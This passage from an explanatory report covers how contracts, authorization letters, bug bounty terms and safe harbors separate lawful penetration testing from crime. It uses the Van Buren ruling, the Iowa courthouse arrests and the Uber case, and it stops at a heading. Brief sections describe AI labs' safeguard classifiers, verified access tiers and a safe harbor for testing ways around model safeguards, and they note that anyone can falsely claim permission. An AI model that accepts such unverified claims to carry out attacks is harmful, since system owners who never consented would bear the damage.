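# Security credentials, contracts and safe harbors as a basis for tiered access to AI hacking capabilities

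## What makes the same attack a service or a crime?

Offensive security means attacking computer systems to find their weaknesses, usually for the people who own them. Its standard product is the penetration test, a time-limited, agreed attack on named systems that ends in a report of the weaknesses the testers exploited. Some organizations also use a red team, a group that imitates a real attacker against the whole organization, often without warning its defenders. Criminals use the same techniques, and the industry distinguishes the two groups largely by paperwork such as contracts, professional certifications, and promises not to prosecute or sue. The most capable AI models can now do a good deal of this work, so the companies that build them have to decide who may use them for it. In 2026 those companies began to rely on much of the same paperwork.

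Suppose a hospital group hires a testing firm for two weeks in March and gives it a list of twelve internet addresses. On the first morning, a tester scans them and finds a patient portal running an old file-transfer program with a published flaw. She runs an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses a software weakness to gain control or access the software was never meant to give, and gets a command line on the server. She finds a plain-text password in a configuration file, uses it to log in to the database, and copies ten patient records as proof. She then stops and writes up her findings, and the hospital pays the firm.

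A thief without a contract could scan the same addresses, run the same exploit, read the same password and copy the same ten records. The hospital's server logs would look much alike in both cases. The thief would probably go on to copy the rest and demand money, and extortion is a separate crime. But even if he stopped at ten records, he would have broken the law and the tester would not have.

### The American and British statutes

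The main federal computer-crime law in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, codified at 18 U.S.C. § 1030. Its broadest clause covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information from a protected computer. A protected computer is any computer used in or affecting interstate commerce, which the Supreme Court said in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) includes at least every computer that connects to the internet. A first offense carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the offender acted for private financial gain, furthered another crime or tort, or took information worth more than $5,000. People who suffer damage or loss can also sue.

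That clause depends on authorization, not on the use of exploits, scanners or malicious software. The Act defines fourteen terms, but "authorization" is not one of them. The clauses on damage depend on the same undefined term. If the tester's exploit accidentally crashes the portal, the hospital suffers the same harm as it would from a thief, but each version of the damage offense requires that either the access or the damage was without authorization. Congress exempted the lawfully authorized work of police and intelligence agencies but not the work of penetration testers, who have only the owner's permission to rely on.

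British law has a similar effect. Under section 1 of the UK Parliament's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offense by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if that access is unauthorized and the person knows it at the time. The maximum sentence is two years. Unlike Congress, Parliament defined "unauthorised". Access is unauthorized if the person is not entitled to control access of that kind to the program or data, and does not have consent to "access by him of the kind in question" from anyone who is so entitled. Consent must therefore come from someone entitled to give it, and it covers only a particular person, kind of access, and program or body of data.

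Whether an attack is a crime also depends on what the attacker knows. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance *Computer Misuse Act* tells prosecutors in England and Wales that recklessness is not enough for a section 1 charge. A tester who honestly misreads an address and breaks into the wrong company's server therefore gains unauthorized access without committing the section 1 offense.

Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act also makes it a crime to supply an "article", including any program or electronic data, in the belief that it is likely to be used for a computer misuse offense. Most hacking tools are dual-use, meaning useful for both defense and crime, so a rule based only on what a tool can do would also criminalize supplying legitimate testers. The Crown Prosecution Service therefore directs prosecutors to consider whether the article is widely used for legitimate purposes,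 whether it is sold through legitimate channels, and how much thought the supplier gave to who would use it. One relevant fact is whether the supplier circulated it to a closed, vetted list of security professionals or posted it openly. Vetting the recipients of a dangerous tool therefore already mattered in criminal law before any AI company tried it.

### What *Van Buren* settled and left open

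Nathan Van Buren was a police sergeant in Georgia who asked an acquaintance, Andrew Albo, for a loan. Albo secretly recorded the request and took it to the local sheriff's office, and the FBI then set up a sting. Albo offered Van Buren around $5,000 to search the state's law enforcement database, supposedly to learn whether a woman Albo had met at a strip club was an undercover officer. Van Buren logged in from his patrol car with his own valid credentials and looked up her license plate. He knew his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him of exceeding authorized access under the CFAA, and the judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

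The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three, relying heavily on the word "so". Under the Act, people exceed authorized access when they use permitted access to obtain information that they are "not entitled so to obtain". The government read "so" as covering any limit that the owner had communicated "specifically and explicitly". On that view, an employee could lawfully open a file in the morning to prepare for a meeting, and commit a federal crime by opening it again in the afternoon to help with a job application to a competitor. Justice Barrett, writing for the majority, read "so" as referring to the method already described in the definition, which is using a computer that one has authorization to access. Someone with access to Folder Y therefore commits no offense under the Act by taking a file from it for a bad reason, but does commit one by getting into Folder X, which is off-limits,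 and taking a file from there.

The government objected that this reading made the word "so" superfluous. The majority answered that without it, a person who downloaded restricted personnel files could argue that he had a right to the paper copies. The majority also relied on the statute's history, since the 1984 version of the clause covered people who used their access for unauthorized "purposes" and Congress removed that language in 1986. Finally, it found the government's reading implausible because employers commonly reserve work computers for business, so an employee who read the news on one would be committing a crime.

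The Court replaced the government's reading with a test it called "gates-up-or-down", under which a person either can or cannot enter a computer, and either can or cannot enter a given area within it. The person's motive doesn't matter, which helped Van Buren but doesn't help a well-meaning stranger. A student who breaks into the hospital's portal to warn the hospital has gone through a closed gate. The text of the CFAA doesn't excuse good intentions, though prosecutors may decline such a case and some owners promise not to sue.

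In a footnote, the Court left open whether only technological, or "code-based", limits on access count as gates, or whether limits in contracts and policies count too. Orin Kerr, a computer-crime scholar at Berkeley who had urged the code-based view on the Court, fairly described the ruling in the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* as one that "doesn't answer everything" but "answers a lot."

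The open question may matter little to an ordinary office worker, but it could matter a great deal to a penetration tester, because the limits on a test are mostly set by a document rather than by the machines. Suppose the hospital gave the tester a temporary account for the fortnight and forgot to close it. On the Monday after the contract ends, she logs in again to check something for her report. Her access is still authorized if only code counts, because the account works, but if contracts count, her authorization ended on Friday. Neither the statute nor *Van Buren* settles which test applies.

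Since then at least one appeals court has leaned toward a code-based test. In August 2025 the Third Circuit decided *NRA Group, LLC v. Durenleau*, a dispute between a company and two former employees. According to the law firm Sidley's *Van Buren in Action* (2025), the court held that employees with legitimate access to company systems do not violate the CFAA by breaking workplace computer policies unless there is "evidence of code-based hacking". The tester should not rely on this too heavily, because the ruling protects people while they hold a job that gives them a login, and her only right to be on the hospital's systems came from a contract that has expired.

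An English court would probably find her Monday login easier to classify. Nobody entitled to control the database still consents to her access, so it is unauthorized, and the dispute would be over whether she knew that. British judges have also been more willing to recognize limits on access that are set outside the computer itself. In the *Allison* case of 1999, the House of Lords held that an employee who could open certain client accounts fell within section 1 when she knowingly obtained data beyond her authority, provided her employer had clearly defined the limits. She had passed the data to people who forged credit cards. Crown Prosecution Service lawyers look for such limits in the employment contract, spoken advice and office practice. Vague drafting therefore makes it harder to prove that someone exceeded their permission.

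### Authorization as a relation

Authorization here means permission to access or attack a system, given by someone entitled to give it. An owner gives it to a particular tester for particular systems, methods and dates, which make up its scope.

Changing any one term can turn the hospital test into an intrusion. If the tester runs the same exploit from the same laptop in April, she is acting two weeks after her authorization ended. If she points it at a thirteenth address, she may hit a machine belonging to another company that never consented. If she passes the job to a friend at another firm, the hospital has not authorized the friend. Consent is also invalid if it was signed by a marketing manager with no authority over the servers, even if everyone acted in good faith. In that case, the tester's best protection in Britain would be that she did not know the manager lacked authority.

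Nobody can tell a lawful attack from a criminal one by studying the technique, because the exploit is identical in both. Studying the person doesn't settle it either. A certificate or a long career is evidence of a tester's skill and perhaps her character, but even the most respected tester in the country is an intruder on any system whose owner has not agreed to the test. Van Buren had a badge and a valid login and was the kind of user a vetting process would approve, yet he sold a search to a man his deputy chief had warned officers about.

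When software acts on its own, it is less obvious who the tester is. A Ninth Circuit ruling on online shopping gives an early answer. Amazon had won an order barring the AI company Perplexity from sending its agent, a program that carries out tasks for a user, to Amazon's site on customers' behalf. The court threw the order out on August 4, 2026. It reasoned that when a user gives the agent a task, the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers, as the law firm Cooley explained in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The court left that ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The judges were deciding only whether Amazon was likely to win, and ordering goods is very different from running exploits. But if the same reasoning applies to hacking, what counts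 when an AI agent attacks a server is whether the person who sent it had permission.

Anyone who has to decide whether to trust an attacker, whether a client, a prosecutor or an AI company, ends up with four questions:

1. Who is the person?
2. Is the firm real?
3. Did the owner consent to this target?
4. Did the conduct stay within the consent?

The law distinguishes a service from a crime by consent and conduct, but checks on identity and employment are easier and can be reused. A passport shows who someone is and a company register shows that a firm exists, and both remain valid for years. Consent to attack a target expires with the engagement, so the next client's consent needs its own proof. Nobody can know before a test whether the tester will stay within that consent, and finding out afterwards may require the owner's logs.

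### Why AI labs face the problem

When a user asks a model to exploit the flaw in the hospital's file-transfer program, the model receives only the request and perhaps some code and scan output. It doesn't receive the contract, if there is one, and a thief can type "I have permission" as easily as a tester can. The AI labs have responded with safeguard classifiers, automated filters that detect and block harmful requests or outputs, and these stop much dual-use work by default. According to Cycode, a software security company that uses Anthropic's Claude models, Anthropic blocks activity with little or no legitimate use, such as writing ransomware, for everyone. It also blocks work such as exploiting vulnerabilities by default, but treats it as high-risk and potentially legitimate. Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, says that Claude may block even authorized penetration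 tests, and offers looser filters to applicants whose identity and work the company has checked. OpenAI runs its own program, and *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (Axios, 2026) described the leading labs as converging on "selective access" for their most cyber-capable models. The labs still rely on the applicant's word that a test of a particular target is authorized. For example, an in-house red team that wants Anthropic's offensive tier has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorizes each test in advance.

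## What do a testing contract and an authorization letter establish?

Four documents usually record the owner's consent to a penetration test. A services agreement sets the general terms between the client and the testing firm, and a statement of work describes one job. Rules of engagement set out how the testers may attack, and an authorization letter is for them to show to a guard or police officer. Some firms combine two or three of these documents, and the names vary.

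### The four papers

The services agreement mostly covers money and confidentiality. Executives or lawyers for both companies sign it, and they tend to argue most over what happens if a test goes wrong, since an exploit can crash the server it runs against. A limitation of liability caps what one company can recover from the other. An indemnity is one company's promise to cover the other's losses if an outsider makes a claim.

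Two well-known guides to testing disagree about who should bear the risk of damage. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) mainly with federal agencies in mind, recommends that outside testers take on some of the risk, which may include paying for damage. Under *Pre-engagement Interactions*, part of the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), a guide by working testers, the client accepts in writing that testing can make systems unstable and agrees not to hold the tester liable for crashes. The difference is probably because NIST was advising buyers of tests and PTES was advising sellers. Some testers refuse to start without such a waiver. *Get out of jail cards* (Cornelius, 2006), a post to a testers' mailing list, called a signed "Hold Harmless"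 document a condition of any test.

A testing contract binds only the companies that signed it. If a tester crashes a server belonging to a third company, the indemnity clause determines which signer ends up paying, but the third company can still sue and a prosecutor can still bring charges.

The statement of work sets the price, dates and deliverables for a single job, and both companies sign it. It protects the testing firm from unpaid extra work and keeps the job within its agreed scope. For example, a client's network manager may phone the tester and ask for a quick look at one more server. PTES warns that such requests often leave no record of who said what, and advises firms to do no extra work until both sides have signed a new statement of work.

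Most of the technical detail is in the rules of engagement. PTES separates the scope, meaning what the testers will attack, from the rules, meaning how they will do it, though in practice one document often holds both. The NIST guide includes a template with sections for:

- the names of the testers and the client's contacts
- the hours of testing and the place the testers will work from
- the addresses they may attack and an "exclude list" of those they may not
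- the handling of any data they collect
- the steps to take if they break something or find a real intruder already inside

Scarfone and colleagues also advise the client to record the internet addresses that the testers will attack from, so that its administrators can tell the test from a real attack. The security firm Praetorian's *Rules of Engagement (RoE) for Continuous Internal Security Testing* limits its testers to one password guess per account per hour when they try common passwords across a client's domain accounts. Under the NIST template, at least the leader of the test team and a senior manager of the client sign the rules. By signing, the client permits attacks that its own policies would normally forbid.

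The authorization letter is a page or two that testers carry, and many call it a "get out of jail free" card. The NIST guide suggests a short memo listing permitted and forbidden activities, the systems covered and someone to call. For tests of physical security, it adds a form with signatures and phone numbers that testers can show to police or guards. *The "Get of Jail Free" Card*, a chapter of a book on physical testing, recommends signatures from two senior officers who will answer their phones during the test. It also recommends carrying more than one copy in case a guard confiscates one.

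In one public sample, *Penetration testing disclaimer*, the client fills in the testers' names and the start and end dates, and the person approving the test states that they have the authority to do so. This claim of authority is an attestation, a signed statement that others accept without independent proof, and the rest of the letter depends on it.

### Forty addresses, ten days

Suppose a regional bus company hires a firm to attack 40 internet addresses from June 1 to June 10. The company's operations director signs all four papers, which refer to the same list of addresses. The company's network uses 37 of them. The other three belong to its hosting provider, and nobody has told the provider about the test.

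| Addresses | Who controls them | What the director's signature covers | Whose consent is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 37 | The bus company | The whole test | Nobody's |
| 38, a rented server that only the bus company uses | The provider owns the machine and the bus company runs the software | The bus company's software and data | The provider's |
| 39, a server that the bus company shares with other customers | The provider, with each customer running its own site | The bus company's site | The provider's, and perhaps the other customers' |
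| 40, the page where the provider's customers log in | The provider | Nothing | The provider's |

An authorization letter can have a full list of systems, the right dates and a director's signature and still not authorize testing of every system listed. PTES notes that clients "do not speak for their third party providers." The NIST guide similarly says that when a client keeps some of its systems on another company's network, the owner of that network usually has to agree to the plan in writing.

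Suppose a tester breaks into address 39 on June 4 and takes control of the whole machine. She can read files that belong to a dentist and a florist who have no connection to the bus company. In Britain, her best defense would again be that she did not know her access was unauthorized, which would be harder to argue if she had looked up the address in a public registry beforehand and seen the provider's name. If the machine crashes, the provider can sue the testing firm. The firm will then look in its services agreement for a promise from the bus company that it controlled every target and would cover claims if it did not.

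The mistake would have been easy to avoid. PTES tells testers to confirm that the client owns every target before they attack anything. Ezel's *Penetration Testing Authorization*, a public template updated in August 2026, makes this a checklist. Nobody may begin until someone has recorded how they verified that the client controls each target, and has written permission from every outside owner, host, tenant or customer. The bus company's testers could have put the last three addresses on the exclude list, started on the other 37 and written to the provider. They would also have needed to check the list again shortly before the test, because cloud customers give up addresses and others take them over, as Amazon Web Services (AWS) warned in a March 2019 version of its *Penetration Testing* policy.

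### How cloud providers stopped asking first

Hosting providers used to give this consent one test at a time. PTES describes an online form that Amazon's customers had to submit and Amazon had to approve before anyone scanned a machine on its cloud. Microsoft also required advance approval for tests on Azure, its cloud platform.

This was an early case of a platform checking authorization before allowing attacks, and cloud providers were well placed to do it. Amazon knew which customer rented each machine, so it could compare a request with its own records. It could also warn its security staff, who would otherwise see only an attack. It could not see the relationship between the customer and an outside testing firm, so it would have had to trust the customer about that.

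Microsoft dropped the requirement on June 15, 2017. It now publishes standing rules that customers and the testers they authorize must follow, and it allows tests only on Azure resources the customer owns. Under Microsoft's *Penetration Testing Rules of Engagement*, anyone who breaks the rules may lose their account or face legal action, and must pay for damage to the cloud or to other customers' data. A later version also covers Microsoft's generative AI services, including Copilot.

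AWS moved in the same direction. By March 2022, according to an archived version of its *Penetration Testing* policy, customers could test their own resources on eight AWS services without asking for approval, but could not attack the services themselves or the infrastructure underneath. If someone complained to AWS about an attack that came from a customer's test, AWS forwarded the complaint to the customer. AWS now tells customers that they need no approval to run penetration tests against or from resources on their own accounts.

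Both companies stopped checking each test in advance and instead gave general permission, with penalties afterwards. This was probably reasonable for ordinary tests, because each company already knew who the customer was and could suspend the account if a test went wrong. Reviewing every request would have taken a lot of staff time and caught few criminals, because they were unlikely to submit requests.

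Providers kept tighter control where a mistake could hurt many customers at once. A denial-of-service test floods a system with traffic to see whether it stays up. AWS's *DDoS Simulation Testing* policy lets vendors authorized as test partners run these tests without asking each time, but AWS can order them to stop at any moment. AWS's *Load and penetration testing* page for its Connect Customer service bars customers from running penetration tests because of the "inherent risk of damage." The Azure site for China still asks for approval and seven days' notice because a test can be "indistinguishable from a real attack," although the same page also includes newer wording that customers need no approval.

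If the bus company's provider had rules like Microsoft's, address 38 would probably need no further paperwork. Address 39 would depend on what the rules allowed on shared machines, and address 40 would stay off limits. An AI company has no such records and doesn't know who owns the machine that a user wants to attack.

### The Dallas County courthouse

A well-known failure of an authorization letter occurred in Adel, Iowa, in 2019. The state's court administration had hired Coalfire, a Colorado security firm, to test the courts' computer systems and buildings. The two sides had signed a master agreement in 2015 for a similar job, and they added a new service order and new rules of engagement for this one. The list of buildings included the Dallas County Courthouse in Adel. Coalfire's testers, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, carried a letter signed by three court employees.

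The fullest account of what followed is *Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a court filing by the testers' lawyer, Martin Diaz. Diaz wrote it to win a lawsuit, and his commentary is openly hostile to the sheriff, but most of the times and quotations it gives for that night come from police cameras.

The test was scheduled for September 8 to 13, and the courts had asked Coalfire not to warn local police. By September 10 the two men had got into the state judicial building in Des Moines and left a business card there, and a court employee had congratulated them. That night they drove to Adel and found a courthouse door unlocked. They shut it, let it lock, and reopened it by working a piece of plastic cutting board through the gap. The alarm went off, and they waited for the police.

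The first officer arrived at about 12:31 a.m. Ten minutes later the testers came downstairs with their hands raised and handed over their driver's licenses and the letter. Sergeant Vanderleest phoned Andrew Shirley, one of the letter's three signers, who said he thought the letter covered the situation. At 12:53 Vanderleest told a deputy, "yep, they're good to go." The deputies told the testers they could leave, but the testers stayed to chat.

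Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived at 12:56. "You realize this isn't the Court's property, it's the County's property," he told the testers. Wynn replied that the state courts had hired them and supplied the address. The sheriff ordered their arrest, and they were in handcuffs by 1:04. They had offered to show the deputies the service order and the rules of engagement on a laptop, but nobody had looked at the documents.

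DeMercurio and Wynn spent about 20 hours in jail on charges of third-degree burglary and possession of burglar's tools. The burglary charge alone carried up to five years in prison. At a hearing that morning, the magistrate raised their bonds from $5,000 to $50,000 each. She later said in an affidavit that she had not known the courts had hired the men, and that she would otherwise have considered releasing them without bond.

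Meanwhile, Coalfire's client, the court administration, said it had hired the company to test electronic access to records, not "forced entry into a building," the Associated Press (2019) reported that September. De Mercurio told IFSEC Global, a security trade publication, that while he was still in jail his boss warned him by phone, "They disavowed you." In a press release quoted in Dark Reading's *6 Best Practices for Performing Physical Penetration Tests*, Coalfire said that it and the court administration had "different interpretations of the scope of the agreement."

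Both sides could cite the documents in their favor. One clause in the rules of engagement set the testing hours at 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. Mountain time, although Iowa is on Central time. Another allowed physical tests "during the day and evening," which the testers read as permission to work at night. Krebs on Security's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020) reports that the contract allowed lockpicking but barred the testers from forcing doors open or subverting alarms. The sheriff thought using a tool to open a locked door amounted to forcing it, though he had heard of no damage at his courthouse.

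The Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019) summarizes an October 4 hearing at which court officials said they had expected the testers to ask before working after hours and to use lockpicks only to reach rooms that the courts controlled. Coalfire had drafted the 2019 contract from the 2015 papers, and no lawyer for the courts had reviewed it. The NIST guide recommends involving lawyers in every intrusive test, and a lawyer might well have caught the contradiction over hours.

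The sheriff objected that the courts had no right to let anyone in, and a clearer contract would not have resolved that objection. The county later argued in court that a state official could not let anyone into a building the county owned (Iowa Capital Dispatch, 2023). This was a serious argument because the building also housed county offices, the sheriff's office provided its security, and the courts used their part rent-free. Officials at the hearing said that the judicial branch had told Coalfire in 2015 that it did not control county courthouses, but may not have repeated this in 2019.

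The testers could reasonably reply that the judiciary had some authority over the courthouse. A judge chaired the committee that oversaw its security, and a judge's 2008 order governed security for everyone who entered. In 2017 the Iowa Supreme Court relied on its constitutional power over the district courts to ban weapons from courtrooms and public areas in every courthouse in the state. It is much less clear whether the judiciary could also authorize outsiders to open the courthouse's outer door at midnight.

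The county attorney reduced the charges to trespass in late October 2019 and dropped them at the end of January 2020. An outside law firm that investigated for the courts found "disagreements and confusion" about the contracts but no deception or ill intent by Coalfire or the court administration, according to KGLO's *New rules for cybersecurity tests after controversial courthouse break-ins*. In October 2019, the Associated Press (2019) reported that the state supreme court had barred further break-in tests of this kind. Because of the arrests, TrustedSec, another security firm, had lawyers draft new contract language for the services agreement, the statement of work and the authorization. It published this language as *Physical Security Assessment Documentation* so that other testers could use it.

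DeMercurio and Wynn sued the county and the sheriff for wrongful arrest and defamation. In a settlement dated January 21, 2026, the defendants agreed to pay $600,000 in return for a release and the dismissal of the case, according to Diaz (2026), in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*. A week later the two men wrote that the settlement confirmed their work had been "authorized, professional, and performed in the public interest" (De Mercurio and Wynn (2026), in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County*). The settlement suggests that the county did not want to defend the arrest before a jury. But it was an agreement between the parties, so it did not decide whether a tenant could authorize a break-in at its landlord's building.

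### What a letter proves, and to whom

Sergeant Vanderleest checked the letter about as thoroughly as a stranger can. Within twelve minutes he had the testers' licenses and had spoken to one of the signers. He learned that the men were probably who they claimed to be and that someone at the courts thought the letter covered the building. He did not learn whether the courts could give permission on the county's behalf, which the letter could not establish.

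The phone call also depended on the signer being genuine, because a burglar can type a letter and put a friend's number on it. In *Get out of Jail Free*, a mailing-list discussion from 2000, a tester who signed himself Gregory expected an intelligent guard to assume that the letter was a trick. It is safer to find the organization's number independently and ask for the signer by name. In Iowa, anyone could have checked the signers in the state's online list of employee salaries. Leonard admitted in his deposition that his office could have looked them up, and said that at one in the morning he "didn't feel like I had to." It is usually harder to confirm at that hour that someone works for a private company.

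The letter's value depends on who reads it. The client and the testing firm learn little from it, because they already have the contract. A prosecutor can treat it as good evidence that the testers believed they had permission, which matters a great deal where the offense requires knowing that access was unauthorized. It gives a guard or a deputy a reason to call and check before making an arrest. An owner of the tested property who never signed the letter can fairly regard it as a private arrangement between other people.

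Testers who work over the internet rarely meet anyone they could show a letter to. Anyone who asks for the papers later may not get them, because clients often require nondisclosure agreements and the NIST guide treats the rules of engagement as sensitive, to be stored securely and shown only to people who need them. Vanderleest knew which building the men had entered, but a reviewer at an AI company who receives a scanned letter or statement of work would have to take the list of targets on trust, perhaps with half of it blacked out. To do better, the reviewer would have to contact the client independently, find out who owns each address, get the consent of any owner other than the client, and repeat all this for each new job.

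## What do bug bounty terms and legal safe harbors permit?

Unlike the two testers arrested in Iowa, who had a letter with their names on it, many people who find flaws in a company's systems have never dealt with the company, and many companies still want to hear from them. A bug bounty program is a standing offer to pay the public or invited researchers for weaknesses they find and report within set rules. A vulnerability disclosure policy sets similar rules without offering money. Under both, the owner consents in advance to attacks by strangers who follow the rules. Many owners add a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against those researchers. Some countries have also written safe harbors into law, which can protect a researcher even when the owner has promised nothing.

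Suppose a parcel company runs a bug bounty program that covers its tracking website. A student looks up a parcel she sent herself and notices that the web address ends in a long number. When she changes the last digit, the site shows her a stranger's name, street and door code. She has found a serious flaw by reading a private record, and whether that was an offense depends largely on the terms the company had already published.

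### What a program's terms cover

A program's scope works like the address list in a penetration test, except that the owner publishes it. HackerOne, which hosts bounty programs for other organizations, says in its help page *Safe Harbor* that adding a safe harbor does not change the scope. The student may test the tracking site, but the safe harbor does not permit her to test the payroll server.

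GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, turns such a list into legal consent. Under its *Rules of Engagement*, research that follows the program's policy counts as "authorized" under the CFAA, California's computer-crime statute and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). The DMCA restricts breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. GitHub waives any claim against researchers for breaking such locks, but only on applications within the program's scope. It also grants a limited exemption from its site policies, which might otherwise forbid the research.

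Most bug bounty programs ban some methods even on systems that are in scope. They often ban flooding a site with traffic, tricking employees into giving up passwords and installing malicious software. These attacks can hurt customers or staff, and the owner usually learns little new from them.

Rules about data limit how far a researcher may go to prove a flaw. The student needs only one stranger's record to prove the flaw she found, or none if she opens a second account of her own. Writing a script to collect 50,000 addresses would prove the same flaw but also cause a data breach. This matters to the company because privacy laws may require it to report a breach. HackerOne suggests that a clear statement of authorization may help a company show that a researcher's access was not a breach.

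GitHub asks researchers to disclose flaws through its program so that it has a chance to fix them before they become public. If a flaw affects another company, GitHub may share the technical details with that company, but only after it has told the researcher and the company has committed not to take legal action. GitHub shares a researcher's name or email address only with their written permission.

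The term on mistakes may be the most important one for a beginner. GitHub promises not to pursue civil or criminal action, or notify the police, over "accidental or good faith violations" of its policy. The promise therefore covers a student who misreads the scope list, but someone who ignores the list on purpose should not expect that protection.

Terms like these combine consent with a promise not to sue. Consent means there is no offense, while the promise only stops one company from suing and doesn't undo any offense. The student has consent as long as she follows the rules on the tracking site. If she strays onto the payroll server by mistake, she has at most the promise, and a prosecutor who hears about it from someone else can still prosecute her.

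### Two standard wordings

Lawyers and researchers have written standard safe harbor texts so that each company doesn't have to draft its own. HackerOne introduced its *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement* in 2022 and now enables it by default for new programs. The disclose.io project publishes a free clause, *Safe Harbor*, that any organization may copy into an existing policy. The table compares the two.

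| Question | HackerOne | disclose.io |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it protect? | People doing good-faith research who make a good-faith effort to follow the program's rules, while the program is active | People doing research under the organization's policy |
| What about honest mistakes? | The good-faith effort is enough | No legal action over accidental, good-faith violations |
| Will the owner go to the police? | It promises not to report the researcher | It promises not to start or support legal action |
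| What about breaking technical locks? | No legal action for bypassing protections on applications in scope | The owner treats this as authorized and brings no claim |
| What if somebody else sues? | The owner will make known that the research was in good faith | The owner will make known that the researcher followed the policy, if she did |
| What should a researcher do when unsure? | Ask before acting | Send a report before going any further |

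HackerOne uses a general definition of good-faith research that matches the one federal prosecutors use almost word for word, so a researcher who meets it can make a similar argument under both definitions. The disclose.io clause instead refers to the organization's own policy, which makes it easier to apply when that policy is clear and less helpful when it is vague.

The difference matters most to someone who makes a mistake. Suppose the student accidentally goes out of scope and an outside company sues her. Under the HackerOne text, the parcel company has promised to speak up for her if she tried in good faith to follow the rules. Under the disclose.io text, it has promised to do so only if she complied with the policy, which she did not. She would still be safe from a lawsuit by the parcel company.

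HackerOne also says that an organization should not decide alone whether research was in good faith. The organization and the researcher should try to agree, and if they can't, they should look to best practices. But HackerOne names no arbitrator, so in a dispute each side would presumably cite the practices that suited it. HackerOne says more firmly that an organization may not withdraw protection once it has applied.

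Neither wording can give consent on behalf of a third party. In HackerOne's text, the owner states that it cannot authorize research on third-party infrastructure, and the disclose.io clause covers only legal claims that the organization controls. If an outside firm runs the chat window on the tracking page, the student needs that firm's permission to attack it, much as the bus company's testers needed the hosting provider's permission.

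Neither wording binds prosecutors. The disclose.io clause has the owner describe the research as "lawful", which a defense lawyer could usefully quote, but a parcel company cannot decide what is lawful. It can only give or withhold its consent, and a court then applies the law to that fact.

In January, HackerOne (2026) added a separate safe harbor for research on AI systems. It covers testing a model for unsafe outputs or ways around its safeguards, which older terms written for security flaws may not protect. It applies to research on an organization's own AI system, not to the use of an AI model to attack other systems.

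### The Uber payment

The best-known dispute over what a bounty program can authorize began with a 2014 data theft from Uber. A hacker found a login key to Uber's storage on Amazon's cloud in code posted publicly on GitHub, and used it to download information about tens of thousands of drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began to investigate Uber's data security. In 2015 Uber hired Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor of computer crime, as its chief security officer. He later testified to the FTC about the company's practices.

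In October 2016, hackers got into Uber's private GitHub account, found Amazon keys in the code, and downloaded the names and license numbers of some 600,000 drivers. They also took the personal details of 57 million customers, according to *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* (2025).

Uber paid the hackers $100,000, nominally through its bug bounty program. In return, they agreed to delete the data and signed a nondisclosure agreement that described the theft as vulnerability research and did not mention that they had downloaded Uber's data. They first signed under pseudonyms, then again under their real names after Sullivan and a group of colleagues tracked them down.

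Nobody at Uber told the FTC about the breach, and Sullivan approved new statements to the agency that the stored data was encrypted, although the theft had exposed unencrypted data. In 2017 Sullivan told Uber's new chief executive that the hackers had downloaded nothing. The chief executive learned the truth, fired Sullivan and announced the breach. One of the hackers, Vasile Mereacre, pleaded guilty under the CFAA in 2019. A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceeding and of misprision, which means concealing a known felony. In 2023 a judge sentenced him to three years of probation.

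On appeal, Sullivan argued that the nondisclosure agreement had authorized the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no longer a felony to conceal. Courthouse News reported that his lawyer told the judges Uber could change its bounty terms whenever it wished. Judge Margaret McKeown objected to "this retroactive pasting over," saying the hackers had not qualified for the program under its terms at the time because they had used a prohibited Amazon key.

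The Ninth Circuit ruled against Sullivan in *United States v. Sullivan* (2025), issued in March and amended in November. McKeown's opinion relied on the grammar of the CFAA, in which "without authorization" modifies the present-tense verb "accesses". A court therefore asks whether a person had permission at the moment of access. The hackers had none, and their conduct "could not be laundered through an NDA."

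In a footnote, the court explains that the rule against retroactive permission also protects honest researchers. If a company could grant permission retroactively, it could withdraw it retroactively too, and access that followed every rule at the time could become a crime. The court also worried about extortion, since thieves could hold stolen data and demand that the company rewrite its bounty terms to excuse them.

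The Security Innovation Network, an industry group, warned that the ruling could discourage companies and ethical hackers from disclosing flaws, according to *How a 'one-off' case could upend the CFAA* (Dinzeo, 2025). A commentator in Infosecurity Magazine's *A Court Ruling on Bug Bounties Just Made the Internet Less Safe* objected that the ruling takes away companies' power to manage their own systems.

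The critics' concern applies to researchers who find a flaw in a company that has no program, report it and are thanked. After *Sullivan*, being thanked doesn't undo any offense the researcher committed, and a security manager who keeps quiet about it might worry about misprision. But that crime requires concealment and knowledge that the conduct was a felony. Sullivan hid a large theft from an agency investigating his company and helped draft a document that misdescribed it. An ordinary manager who thanks a researcher and fixes the flaw has done nothing similar. The ruling also leaves companies free to promise not to sue.

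The Supreme Court declined to hear Sullivan's case (*Order List*, June 29, 2026), so the Ninth Circuit's reading stands in California and the other western states it covers. The Ninth Circuit expressly did not decide whether a bounty program can authorize qualified researchers in advance. A program probably can, since the CFAA does not require an owner to know the names of the people it authorizes. The industry generally relies on this, but the Ninth Circuit has yet to confirm it.

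HackerOne advises companies against safe harbors that begin only when a researcher accepts the program's terms, often while submitting a report, because they leave it unclear whether earlier work is protected. *Sullivan* strengthens that advice, because consent that starts when the student submits her report comes too late to cover her reading of the stranger's record.

### What federal prosecutors promise

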